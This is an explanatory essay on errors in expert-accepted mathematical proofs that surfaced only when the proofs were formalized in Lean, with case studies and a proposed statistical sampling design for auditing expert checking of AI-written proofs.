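# Errors in AI-written proofs found only by later Lean formalization, and how to use them to audit expert checking

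## What formalization checks and what counts as an error found late

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from what mathematicians have already established. Almost all proofs are informal, meaning that mathematicians write them in ordinary prose mixed with symbols and other mathematicians check them by reading. Formalizing a statement or proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, that is exact enough for a computer to check every inference. Occasionally, somebody formalizes a proof that experts have already approved and finds a gap or a false step in it.

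These finds matter more now that AI systems write proofs faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts at once. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, and 300 of the remaining 719 had their main result formalized in Lean. For the other 419, readers have only the written proof and the assurance of whoever vouches for it. The errors that formalization later finds are direct evidence of how reliable such assurances are.

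### How experts read a proof

Every informal proof has gaps, most of them deliberate. Nobody could follow a proof that spelled out each line of algebra, so authors leave out whatever they expect the reader to supply. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), drawing on the philosopher Don Fallis, distinguishes steps that an author worked through and then left out from steps that the author never verified. Some published proofs also contain steps that no mathematician has ever verified. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee and judged gaps of this last kind to be "while not necessarily few, quite innocent".

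The same habit makes mistakes harder to notice. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that a checker who judges a proof as a whole can miss a flaw in a step the proof omits. A false step and a skipped routine step look the same on the page, since both come after "clearly" or "it follows that".

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston wrote that when he read a paper in a field he knew, he would look over several paragraphs, recognise the idea they carried, and treat the formal details as redundant. Mathematicians also cite theorems without reading the papers that prove them, so long as people in the field are comfortable with the result. Thurston thought the system worked well on the whole, but he attributed its reliability to careful thinking about ideas, and he considered people "usually not very good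 in checking formal correctness".

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a sense of "smell" by which experienced readers judge how convincing an argument is well before they check its steps. They often check plausible arguments only minimally and are very sceptical of surprising ones. Papers in some fields now run past a hundred pages, and possibly nobody checks them line by line unless their results are among the most important.

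There is contrary evidence, though only about where experts look. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked the eye movements of expert mathematicians reading research papers and found no sign of skimming. Both accounts can be right, because an expert can look at every line and still see little reason to stop at a step that seems routine.

Experts learned to spot suspicious proofs by reading human work, where a weak proof usually shows signs of trouble in the writing. A weak AI-written proof may lack these signs. Developers train AI models to produce text that resembles correct human proofs, as Klowden and Tao note, so the output can look flawless and still contain an elementary blunder.

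### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. In the workflow that *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) describes, the user imports definitions and theorems from the Mathlib library, writes a statement in Lean, and writes a proof using commands called tactics. Lean then checks the proof. In August 2026, Mathlib held 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, written by 770 contributors.

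A tactic acts on a goal, meaning a statement that remains to be proved. One of de Moura's examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, where "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The first tactic uses the assumption that n is odd to introduce a number k₁ with n = 2k₁ + 1. The next unfolds the goal, which is now to find a k such that (2k₁ + 1)(2k₁ + 1) = 2k + 1. The person writing the proof supplies k = 2k₁k₁ + 2k₁, and an arithmetic procedure confirms that the two sides are equal. This leaves no goals, so the proof is finished. If k were wrong, the last goal would stay open and Lean would report an error.

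Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs, but users don't need to trust them. A tactic only assembles a proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a small separate part of Lean, the kernel, then checks the whole proof. Users do need to trust the kernel, though they can also check proofs independently. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another complete checker, which can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50% slower than the official one.

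Lean lets an author type `sorry` in place of a proof, carry on with the rest of the argument, and come back later. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, as Lean's manual warns, "can be used to prove anything". The introduction to the tutorial *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem in a line or two and "proves" it with a single `sorry`, adding that this is cheating.

Lean's editor shows check marks beside a proved theorem even when an earlier result that the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals the `sorry` by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. A finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

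### A dropped case, and where Lean stops

Here is a deliberately small informal proof.

*Claim.* Let a, x and y be real numbers. If a·a·x = a·a·y, then a·x = a·y.

*Proof.* Divide both sides by a.

Many readers will nod at this. But nobody can divide by a when a is zero, and the proof has nothing to offer for that case. In Lean, the same argument looks like this:

```lean
example (a x y : ℝ) (h : a * (a * x) = a * (a * y)) :
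    a * x = a * y := by
  refine mul_left_cancel₀ ?_ h
```

The last line invokes Mathlib's rule for cancelling a common factor. As LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.GroupWithZero.Defs* shows, the rule needs two inputs: a proof that the factor is not zero, and a proof that the two products are equal. The author has the equality, under the name `h`. The author has no proof that a is nonzero, and the `?_` marks the blank. Lean reports an unsolved goal:

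```
⊢ a ≠ 0
```

The proof can't continue, because nothing in the hypotheses excludes a = 0 and so no tactic can close that goal. Lean catches this error through the conditions attached to the theorems, one of which is unmet here. It does allow division by zero. An author may write 1/0 because, as LeanSearch's *Groups with an adjoined zero element* explains, Mathlib defines the inverse of zero as zero.

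The proof can be repaired with one line noting that if a = 0, both sides of the conclusion are zero. The claim was therefore true, and only the proof was defective. Removing one factor of a from each side gives the claim "if a·x = a·y, then x = y". The same one-line proof looks just as good, but this claim is false, since 0·0 = 0·1. A user on the Lean community's chat forum got this counterexample after asking why Lean would not let him cancel (Jones 2023, *mul_left_cancel on reals*).

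Another learner, Cerrillo (2022), ran into the condition in *second degree equation* when trying to multiply through by 4a to prove the quadratic formula. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that Lean would add 4a ≠ 0 as an extra goal. He also pointed out that the theorem as typed was false anyway, for instance when a = b = 0 and c = 1, which Cerrillo had not noticed.

### Three questions that people run together

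Is the theorem true? Is the written proof correct? Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem?

The written proof is faulty with either one or two factors of a, but the theorem is true with two and false with one. In Cerrillo's case, the textbook mathematics was correct. A human reader knows from the word "quadratic" that a is not zero, but the Lean version left that condition out, so he was trying to prove a different statement. A Lean statement that differs from its informal original in this way is a misformalization.

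Even a famous theorem can be formalized incorrectly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2, assuming the natural numbers start at 1. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI system that lets them start at 0. It could then produce a certified proof that Fermat was wrong, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. The version in Mathematics in Lean excludes this counterexample by requiring the product of the three numbers to be nonzero. Lean's kernel would not have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the statement as typed. Lean's manual separates the question "what does the theorem statement mean" from whether the proof is valid, and people have to settle the question of meaning. Rothgang's slides make a similar point: "You would still need to review the definitions!"

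If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts a complete proof of it, the theorem is true, barring a fault in Lean's logic or in the kernel. The written proof may still be wrong, because the formalizer may have proved the theorem by a different argument. According to The Indian Express, one preprint argues that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Testing a written proof requires a faithful formalization, whose statements, definitions and main steps match those of the informal text.

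A stalled formalization is weak evidence of an error in the written proof, because the formalizer may have run out of time or skill. It counts against the proof only once someone shows that a particular step does not follow.

### Acceptance, late-exposed errors and lag

A proof is accepted when named experts state, on a known date, that it is correct. A grading panel's mark counts, as does a signed public statement by mathematicians who have read the proof. A journal's decision comes close, but journals usually don't name their referees. Posting a preprint doesn't count, and neither does a long record of citations, because Thurston reported that mathematicians cite papers they haven't read.

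Experts do not all mean the same thing when they accept a proof. Greiffenhagen, in *checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, drew on 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other correspondence. He found that mathematicians think peer review "adds a bit of certainty" but does not guarantee correctness. People involved in a review can also disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps. Thurston recalled that experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to be "basically correct" because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. An auditor who records only "accepted" would not distinguish that kind of acceptance from one based on a line-by-line reading.

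A late-exposed error is a defect in an accepted informal proof that someone first finds while formalizing it. This definition deliberately excludes errors like the one in Edward Nelson's claimed proof, in 2011, that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for arithmetic, contradict each other. Klowden and Tao recount that Nelson withdrew the claim after a subtle flaw came to light. The claim had never been accepted, and resolving it took no formalization.

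Omitting routine work does not count as a defect either, or every informal proof would fail. It is harder to say which work is routine. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a grading policy that ignores omitted algebra if a competent reader could fill it in mechanically. The policy flags a step if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. Its examples of errors include a case analysis that omits a required case. The missing a = 0 above is hard to classify under this policy because it is an omitted case that any competent reader could supply.

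Lag is the time from a proof's acceptance to the exposure of its defect. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen quotes, thought that mistakes in informal proofs might take decades to find, "if not centuries". Part of any lag is the wait until somebody starts formalizing the proof.

### Formalization as a delayed audit

That wait used to be close to indefinite because formalization took so much work. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, the referees spent years on the proof and could not certify it as a whole. The later formal proof took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Klowden and Tao estimate that in 2026 formalizing a proof still usually takes five to ten times the effort of writing it informally. Autoformalization, where an AI system does the translating, is quickly reducing that effort. According to The Indian Express,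 Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's proof.

As formalization gets easier, it becomes conceivable to audit expert checking. Experts read a proof and accept it on a known date. Later, someone formalizes the same proof faithfully, and Lean's kernel checks it without relying on the referees' opinion, the author's reputation or how plausible the argument seems. The result shows whether the experts were right to accept the proof or missed a step that doesn't follow. Repeating this over enough accepted proofs would measure how reliable expert checking is, independently of the experts' own judgement. For AI-written proofs, that would help show how much weight to give an expert's approval.

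Using errors found by later formalization to audit expert checking has three weaknesses. First, the proofs that people choose to formalize are not a fair sample of the proofs that experts accept. Second, a formalizer who comes across a faulty step can replace it with a correct one and leave no record of the fault. Third, many accepted proofs rely on concepts that Lean's libraries do not yet contain.

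## Errors that formalization found in human-written proofs

The best-documented errors found by formalization are in proofs that people wrote. Usually the theorem was true and only its proof needed repair. The exception is a theorem from physics that was itself false and went uncorrected for twenty years.

### A false theorem about the Higgs potential

In 2006 the physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. The Standard Model has one Higgs doublet, a field whose value at each point is a pair of complex numbers, and the extension has two. A formula called the potential assigns an energy to every choice of values for the two fields. The potential is stable if this energy has a lower bound. Theorem 1 gave a test for stability, and the paper became a standard reference.

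In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) meant to copy a paper's result into Physlib, a Lean library for physics, as "a tick-box exercise". He picked that paper because its mathematical style would make it easy to formalize and he thought an error unlikely. He knew of nothing in the literature suggesting that its Theorem 1 was wrong.

The mistake is easiest to see if we describe the two fields by a size K₀, which is a positive number, and a direction k, which is a point in the unit ball in three dimensions. The potential then has the form

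V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction but not on the size. Fix one direction. If J₄(k) is positive, the squared term dominates once K₀ is large, so V can fall only so far. If J₄(k) is zero, V never goes below zero as long as J₂(k) is not negative. The 2006 authors claimed that the potential is stable exactly when every direction passes this check.

Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that every stable potential passes the check, which is half of the claim. The other half, that every potential that passes is stable, is false. The check guarantees a lower bound along each direction, but stability requires a single lower bound for all directions.

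In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². Every direction passes the check, because J₄ is a square and is zero only at k₁ = 1, where k₂ must be zero too. The directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) approach that point as θ shrinks to zero. Completing the square shows that the lowest value of V in each of these directions is −¼cot²(θ/2), which is about −25 when θ is 0.2 and about −250,000 when θ is 0.002. At θ = 0 itself, V is zero. So V has a lowest value in every direction, but these values have no lower bound across directions, and the potential is unstable.

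Tooby-Smith suspects that many readers would mistake this potential for a stable one, which may help explain why nobody objected for twenty years. He proved in Lean that an unstable potential passes the check, so the step is certainly wrong. He did not formalize Theorem 1, but he argues that it must also be false because it reworks the same claim. His corrected test requires that J₄ is never negative and that one constant c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4c·J₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. The shared floor is then −c.

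The error probably matters little in practice. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists consider only the quartic part of the potential when they discuss stability, and the error does not change their conclusions. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization.

### True theorems with faulty proofs

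An older slip came to light during the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles and his collaborators relied on, among many other tools, a theory of "divided powers", and *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) presents its subject as one step towards a formal proof of the theorem. Divided powers are a substitute for the expressions xⁿ/n! in settings where nobody can divide by n!. In 1965 the mathematician Norbert Roby constructed the most general algebra with such powers for any given module. (A module is like a vector space, except that its scalars come from a ring, where division may be impossible.)

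Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, locate the mistake in the proof of Roby's Lemma 8. Write Γ_R(M) for the algebra that Roby built from a module M with scalars in R. If we enlarge the scalars from R to S, the correct rule is

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M)

where the symbol ⊗ stands for the enlarging and is taken over R. Roby wrote Γ_S(M) on the right, so he enlarged the scalars of the algebra but not those of the module inside it. The two are different. Let R be the real numbers, S the complex numbers, and M the complex numbers again. M is one-dimensional over the complex numbers, but if we treat it as a real module and then enlarge its scalars, we get something two-dimensional. Roby then used the false rule to put divided powers on an algebra.

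Roby had proved the correct rule in an earlier paper but later misquoted it. A referee who remembered the earlier theorem could easily have read the later line as a citation of it and missed the error.

Roby's theorem is still true. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketched a proof that avoids the faulty lemma, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández based their formal construction on the same principle. In late 2025 that construction was about 900 lines of Lean and still assumed one of Roby's other results as an axiom. Fermat's Last Theorem also holds, because Claude has proved it in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, that proof contains no `sorry` and depends only on the three standard axioms.

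The error in Roby's lemma may not be the only one that formalization found. In *Formalizing Fermat*, a talk about the project he leads, Buzzard (2025) listed holes in "some old mathematics" among the consequences he had not expected.

Sébastien Gouëzel found a more serious gap while using Isabelle, another proof assistant, to try to formalize a theorem that Vladimir Shchur had published in 2013 about the Morse lemma. In certain negatively curved spaces, the lemma guarantees that a path that is roughly the shortest between two points stays close to a shortest path. Shchur's theorem gave optimal bounds on how close. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), a survey of what formalization offers mathematicians, describes the repair as nontrivial. Gouëzel and Shchur published the corrected version together in 2019, with the bounds intact.

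The formalization of the Kepler proof produced by far the most corrections. Hales published the original proof in 2005, and he and his collaborators published a revision in 2010 after formalization had exposed one error that needed a major correction. They also fixed hundreds of small errors. *Mathematics and the formal turn* quotes Hales and his colleagues calling such fixes "a routine part of any formalization project". If that is right, small errors are so common in published proofs that formalizers hardly think them worth reporting. But the Kepler proof is a poor test of expert checking, because its referees never claimed to have certified all of it.

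In 2023 Terence Tao formalized his own new paper on a Maclaurin-type inequality in Lean and found a mistake, which he was able to fix. The case supports formalizing one's work early, but it is a poor test of expert checking because Tao was checking his own work and no referee's judgement was involved.

### Fifty theorem statements from the *Annals*

These cases came to light one at a time, when somebody happened to be formalizing the right paper. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a systematic check, although it covers only theorem statements, not proofs. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues considered all 207 papers that the *Annals*, a top pure mathematics journal, published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. Over ten months, they stated the main results of 50 of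 them in Lean by hand.

They rated each paper from 1 to 5 by how hard its main theorem would be to state in Lean and began with the easiest, so the dataset of 50 isn't a random sample. It includes 36 of the 40 papers rated 1, 11 of the 37 rated 2, three of the 56 rated 3, and none of the 74 rated 4 or 5. Number theory accounts for 20 of the 50, and partial differential equations for two.

Mathematicians on the team reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran three AI audits on each file, with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. It prompted the models to look for subtle errors that would make the Lean statement wrong or unfaithful to the paper. The audits found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers and mistakes by the formalizers for 11. For the other seven, the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without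 it.

Browning and colleagues list ten slips in nine papers. Human reviewers caught the slips in two of those papers, and the AI audits exposed those in the other seven. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on the Galois groups of random polynomials is false for degree 2, so the statement has to require degree 3 or more. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao requires a set to be nonempty, but the paper leaves this condition implicit. A bound by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail when a parameter T equals 1.

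Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park proved an upper bound on a positive quantity. The bound contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ, but they did not state that ℓ must be at least 2. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero, so the theorem as printed would require the positive quantity to be at most zero.

These missing hypotheses do not mean that the proofs failed, because a proof fails only when it does not establish what its author meant to prove. No specialist would read the theorem of Frankston and his co-authors as a claim about ℓ = 1, and the argument needs no change once the missing condition is added. Where the human reviewers found missing hypotheses, the team consulted the papers' authors to confirm that adding them changed neither the meaning nor the correctness of the intended result. The two-Higgs-doublet theorem is different because its authors explicitly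 meant to cover borderline potentials, and their test gives the wrong answer for some of them. Adding an assumption to rescue the theorem would exclude cases that it was written to settle.

A missing assumption in a theorem's statement can also be an error in its proof. In a theorem by Park and Huy Tuan Pham, the missing assumption is that a certain average E is positive and finite. The last step of their proof derives a contradiction from the inequality E ≥ (L/L′)·E, where L is larger than L′. If E is zero, the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which is not a contradiction. This is the same oversight as cancelling a factor without checking that it isn't zero. Adding the assumption repairs the proof, and the error should rank near the bottom of any sensible severity scale.

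The formalizers were experienced, wrote each statement by hand and reviewed it carefully, but their 11 mistakes still affected more than a fifth of the statements. The AI audits therefore traced errors to the Lean version more often than to the paper. Formal Conjectures, a much larger collection with 3,604 statements, had 511 merged fixes for misformalizations by October 2, 2026. An auditor who counted every mismatch between a paper and its Lean version as an error in the paper would badly overstate how often experts miss errors.

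The team recorded the slips it found in the papers. One was in Bhargava's theorem, which is false as printed and needs the condition "n ≥ 3". If the team had added the condition without recording the change, nobody would have known about the error.

On August 17, 2026, the statements appeared on LeanEval, a public leaderboard where anyone can submit Lean proofs. By October 2, LeanEval had accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had proved all 40, and the next four entrants had proved 34, 33, 23 and 20. The accepted proofs cover 28 of the 36 papers rated 1, all 11 rated 2, and one of the three rated 3.

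This is good evidence that the 40 theorems, with their statements corrected, are true. It is much weaker evidence that the published proofs are correct, because LeanEval accepts any valid proof of a theorem, not just the published one. Entrants also differed in computing budget, human help, and access to the paper. Ten theorems still had no accepted proof after six weeks, but this does not count against their authors.

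### The cases and their lags

Each lag in the table below starts in the year of publication, because the journals' referees left no statement with a name and date. Where the date of discovery is uncertain, the lag ends in the year a correction or a description of the error appeared.

| Case | Published | Exposed | Found or reported by | Defect | Was the theorem true? | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
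| Roby's divided powers | 1965 | by 2025 | Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández | misquoted rule in Lemma 8 | yes | about 60 years |
| Two-Higgs-doublet stability | 2006 | 2026 | Tooby-Smith | separate floors mistaken for a shared one | no | 20 years |
| Shchur's Morse lemma bounds | 2013 | by 2019 | Gouëzel | gap that took a nontrivial repair | yes | up to 6 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 2005 | by 2010 | Hales and collaborators | one major error and hundreds of small ones | yes | up to 5 years for the major error |
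| Seven *Annals* theorems | 2020–2026 | 2026 | AI audits run by Browning and colleagues | missing assumptions | false as printed | up to 6 years |
| Tao's Maclaurin-type inequality | 2023 | 2023 | Tao | slip in his own new paper | yes | under a year |

Each lag includes the wait for someone to formalize the proof, so the lags are a poor measure of how hard the errors were to see. Roby's misquotation, for example, lasted about sixty years even though it takes only one line to explain.

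We also can't calculate an error rate from the table. We would need the total number of accepted proofs that people have formalized faithfully, and nobody keeps a list of the formalizations that found no errors. People write papers about the false theorems they find, but when a published proof turns out to be sound, they just add the formalization to a library.

Tooby-Smith found a serious error in one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone had tried to formalize. He had expected the paper to be correct, so he raises the "worrying extrapolation" that the physics literature contains many such errors. He may be right, but we can't estimate the error rate without knowing how many papers people had tried to formalize. One serious error in three papers would be much more alarming than one in forty. He mentions that earlier work had turned up only minor imprecisions, and cites a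 formalization of a theorem in quantum information, which should be counted along with any others that went smoothly.

The *Annals* dataset also includes the 32 papers where the audits found nothing significant, so a rate can be calculated. Seven of the 50 papers, or 14%, had missing assumptions in their theorems. But the theorems were mostly easy to state in Lean, and the team did not check any of the published proofs.

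## How to choose which accepted proofs to formalize

To learn how often experts accept a flawed proof, an auditor has to pick proofs without regard to how easy, famous or suspicious they are. Apparently nobody has done this yet.

### Why today's formalizations are not a sample

Formalizers choose famous results. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (Boldt, 2026) recounts how an AI system disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 and a Lean version followed a month later. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about graphs, came with a Lean version in July. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops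 the language, declared "full confidence" in it a day later. A lemma in a minor journal gets no such attention from formalizers and has fewer readers, so an error rate based on famous proofs would probably make expert checking look more reliable than it is.

Convenience matters at least as much. Browning and colleagues stated the main theorems of eight of the 13 *Annals* papers in combinatorics, but of none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes research in economics and computation, found Lean better suited to discrete arguments than to continuous probability. If experts make most of their mistakes in long analytic estimates, formalizing combinatorics proofs won't reveal it.

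Other formalizers pick papers because they already know something is wrong. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents software in which AI agents translate a statistics paper's own proofs into Lean, step by step. Given the uncorrected versions of three published papers, with the public corrections hidden from the agents, the software found the published error every time. This is good evidence that the software can find errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many statistics papers contain them, because all three papers were already known to be faulty.

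Adding a few supposedly sound papers for comparison doesn't fix this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared withdrawn papers with controls from the same field and year. Of its seven successful formalizations, all four from withdrawn papers were faithful, but none of the three from controls were. The controls tended to have longer, more complicated statements, and the AI model used had been chosen for its performance on those same withdrawn papers. As a result, the controls could not show how often the method raises false alarms.

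AI laboratories also select which results to publish. Before its October release, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model, and according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it published the results it judged significant enough. A laboratory could also try to formalize everything, publish what passes, and quietly repair or drop the rest, and outsiders couldn't tell from the published files. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, calls its contents "a selection of ten results", and Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

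In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and quote Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Errors found by formalization have the same problem, because they are reported without a count of the proofs in which formalization found no error.

### Registering, drawing and reporting

An audit can supply the denominator for an error rate if the auditors set the rules before anyone knows the results. Nobody seems to have run such an audit on accepted proofs, but it could work as follows.

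On the day experts accept a proof, they enter it in a public registry. They record their names, the date, the exact text they read, their confidence that the proof is correct (as a percentage), and whether they checked every line or only the main argument. They also record whether a Lean version already exists, because experts who know that Lean has passed a proof are no longer relying only on their own reading.

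Freezing the text matters because proofs can change soon after release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised 14 of its manuscripts the day after releasing them, in some cases to repair proofs. Someone who formalized a repaired version would be testing a text that the first readers never saw. A registry needs the earlier versions, which OpenAI keeps public.

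Independent auditors cannot formalize a secret proof until it is released. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a 1,147-page AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, that OpenAI has withheld while five physicists review it. The committee could still register a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Once OpenAI released the proof, anyone could confirm that it was the text the committee had approved.

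Next, the auditors close the list that serves as the sampling frame on a fixed date. Every accepted proof that meets the entry rules stays on it, even if nobody can formalize it yet. The 207 *Annals* papers would make a decent frame, although their referees are anonymous. The OpenAI manuscripts can't be used yet, because publication alone doesn't count as acceptance.

The auditors draw proofs at random only after referees have accepted them. Referees who knew in advance which papers would be audited might read those papers with unusual care, and the audit would then overestimate the quality of ordinary refereeing. To rule out a rigged draw, the auditors can publish their selection program beforehand and feed it a number nobody controls, such as the result of a later national lottery.

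Before the draw, the auditors also promise to publish the outcome for every proof drawn, including those they give up on. She and Wang's software has a verdict for these, "unfinished", which comes with a reason and doesn't count against the paper. Leaving them out can badly distort the result. If the auditors draw 59 proofs, find 50 sound, and abandon nine, the share of flawed proofs in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 15%, but reporting "no flaws in 50" would hide that uncertainty.

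Mathematicians have already kept such promises in related work. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems, gave five AI systems the same budget of $300 per problem, and reported all the results. One system scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a public database that tracks AI attempts at Erdős problems and shows success rates of one to two percent. She and Wang wrote down the expected verdicts before each run. They still recorded a disagreement in one case where they later decided that the software had been right and their answer key too generous.

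### How many proofs an audit needs

Suppose a share p of the accepted proofs are flawed. The chance that n randomly drawn proofs all turn out sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and the 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, an audit needs 59 proofs without a single flaw. Ruling out 1% takes 299. Small frames need slightly fewer, and for the 207 *Annals* papers 49 sound proofs would be enough to exclude a rate above 5%.

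Even if only 1% of accepted proofs are flawed, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one flawed proof. One flawed proof in 59 raises the upper bound on the flaw rate to 7.8%. An auditor who wants to rule out a flaw rate of 5% while allowing for one flawed proof should plan on 93 proofs from the start, because adding proofs after a disappointing result invalidates the bound.

Detecting a change over time costs much more. Say the flaw rate was 5% in one period and 10% in the next, perhaps because AI-written proofs had become more common. The auditors want an 80% chance of noticing, and they accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none. The number of proofs needed in each period is

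n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. This comes to about 435. The *Annals* publishes around 32 papers a year, so it would take more than 13 years to fill one period. An audit of this size would have to pool many journals or look at AI-written proofs, which arrive in far greater numbers.

Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a flawed proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tested its AI checker, OSVerify, on 11 OpenAI preprints. The checker found nontrivial mistakes in all of them, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. If every nontrivial mistake counts, a few AI-written proofs may be enough to show that the rate is high. Rarer defects, such as those that invalidate a theorem, require larger samples.

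The smaller designs look affordable. *EconCSLib* reports an AI cost of at least $16,000 for its first 13 finished papers and about five in progress, or roughly $900 a paper. At that price, 59 proofs would cost about $50,000, 299 would cost about $270,000, and two periods of 435 proofs each would cost about $770,000. These estimates exclude human time and optimistically assume that a random proof is no harder to formalize than those chosen for *EconCSLib*.

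### Manuscripts that share a lemma

All of these figures assume that the proofs are independent, and AI-written proofs often aren't. OpenAI sorted its release into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, so an auditor who counted them as three independent failures would count one mistake three times.

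The solution is to treat manuscripts that depend on the same new lemma as a single cluster. If each cluster has m manuscripts and the auditors formalize all of them, a sample of n manuscripts is worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ runs from 0, when knowing that one manuscript is flawed tells us nothing about its relatives, to 1, when they all stand or fall together. A hundred manuscripts in pairs are worth 67 if ρ is 0.5 and only 50 if ρ is 1.

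Drawing clusters and then formalizing one random manuscript from each usually takes less work. A manuscript in a cluster of five is then a fifth as likely to be chosen as one that stands alone, so it has to count five times as much in the final rate. Even if experts accepted everything in the OpenAI release, this method would yield at most 372 manuscripts, fewer than the 435 needed for one period.

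OpenAI's families are a reasonable starting point for the clusters, but auditors would have to check them, because two alternative proofs of one theorem may share no lemma and manuscripts in different families may share one. Clustering by lemma also misses the kinds of error that a single AI model repeats across unrelated problems. An audit of one model's output is therefore weak evidence about another's, however many manuscripts it covers.

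### Strata and weights

Some proofs cost far more to formalize than others. A simple random sample ignores this. A stratified sample divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. The standard rule from survey sampling is to make the number drawn from stratum h proportional to

N_h·σ_h / √c_h

where N_h is the number of proofs in the stratum and c_h is the cost of formalizing one. The third quantity, σ_h, measures how much the outcomes vary. For a guessed flaw rate p it equals √(p(1 − p)). So the auditors draw more from strata that are large, uncertain or cheap. Cost enters through a square root, which means that proofs nine times as expensive get a third of the places they would otherwise have had.

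The guesses can be rough, because a bad one wastes some money but doesn't bias the result. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to look for errors in more than 65,000 papers, and it flagged 6.1% of those in category theory and 11.4% of those in dynamical systems. Such flags can't replace Lean formalization, but they are good enough for planning.

Take a frame of 400 accepted proofs, of which 300 are cheap and 100 are costly, and a budget of 150 units.

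| | Cheap proofs | Costly proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the frame | 300 | 100 |
| Cost of each | 1 | 9 |
| Guessed flaw rate | 4% | 10% |
| σ | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| N·σ/√c | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Number drawn | 59 | 10 |
| Total cost | 59 | 90 |
| Flaws found (invented) | 3 | 2 |
| Flaw rate in the sample | 5.1% | 20% |

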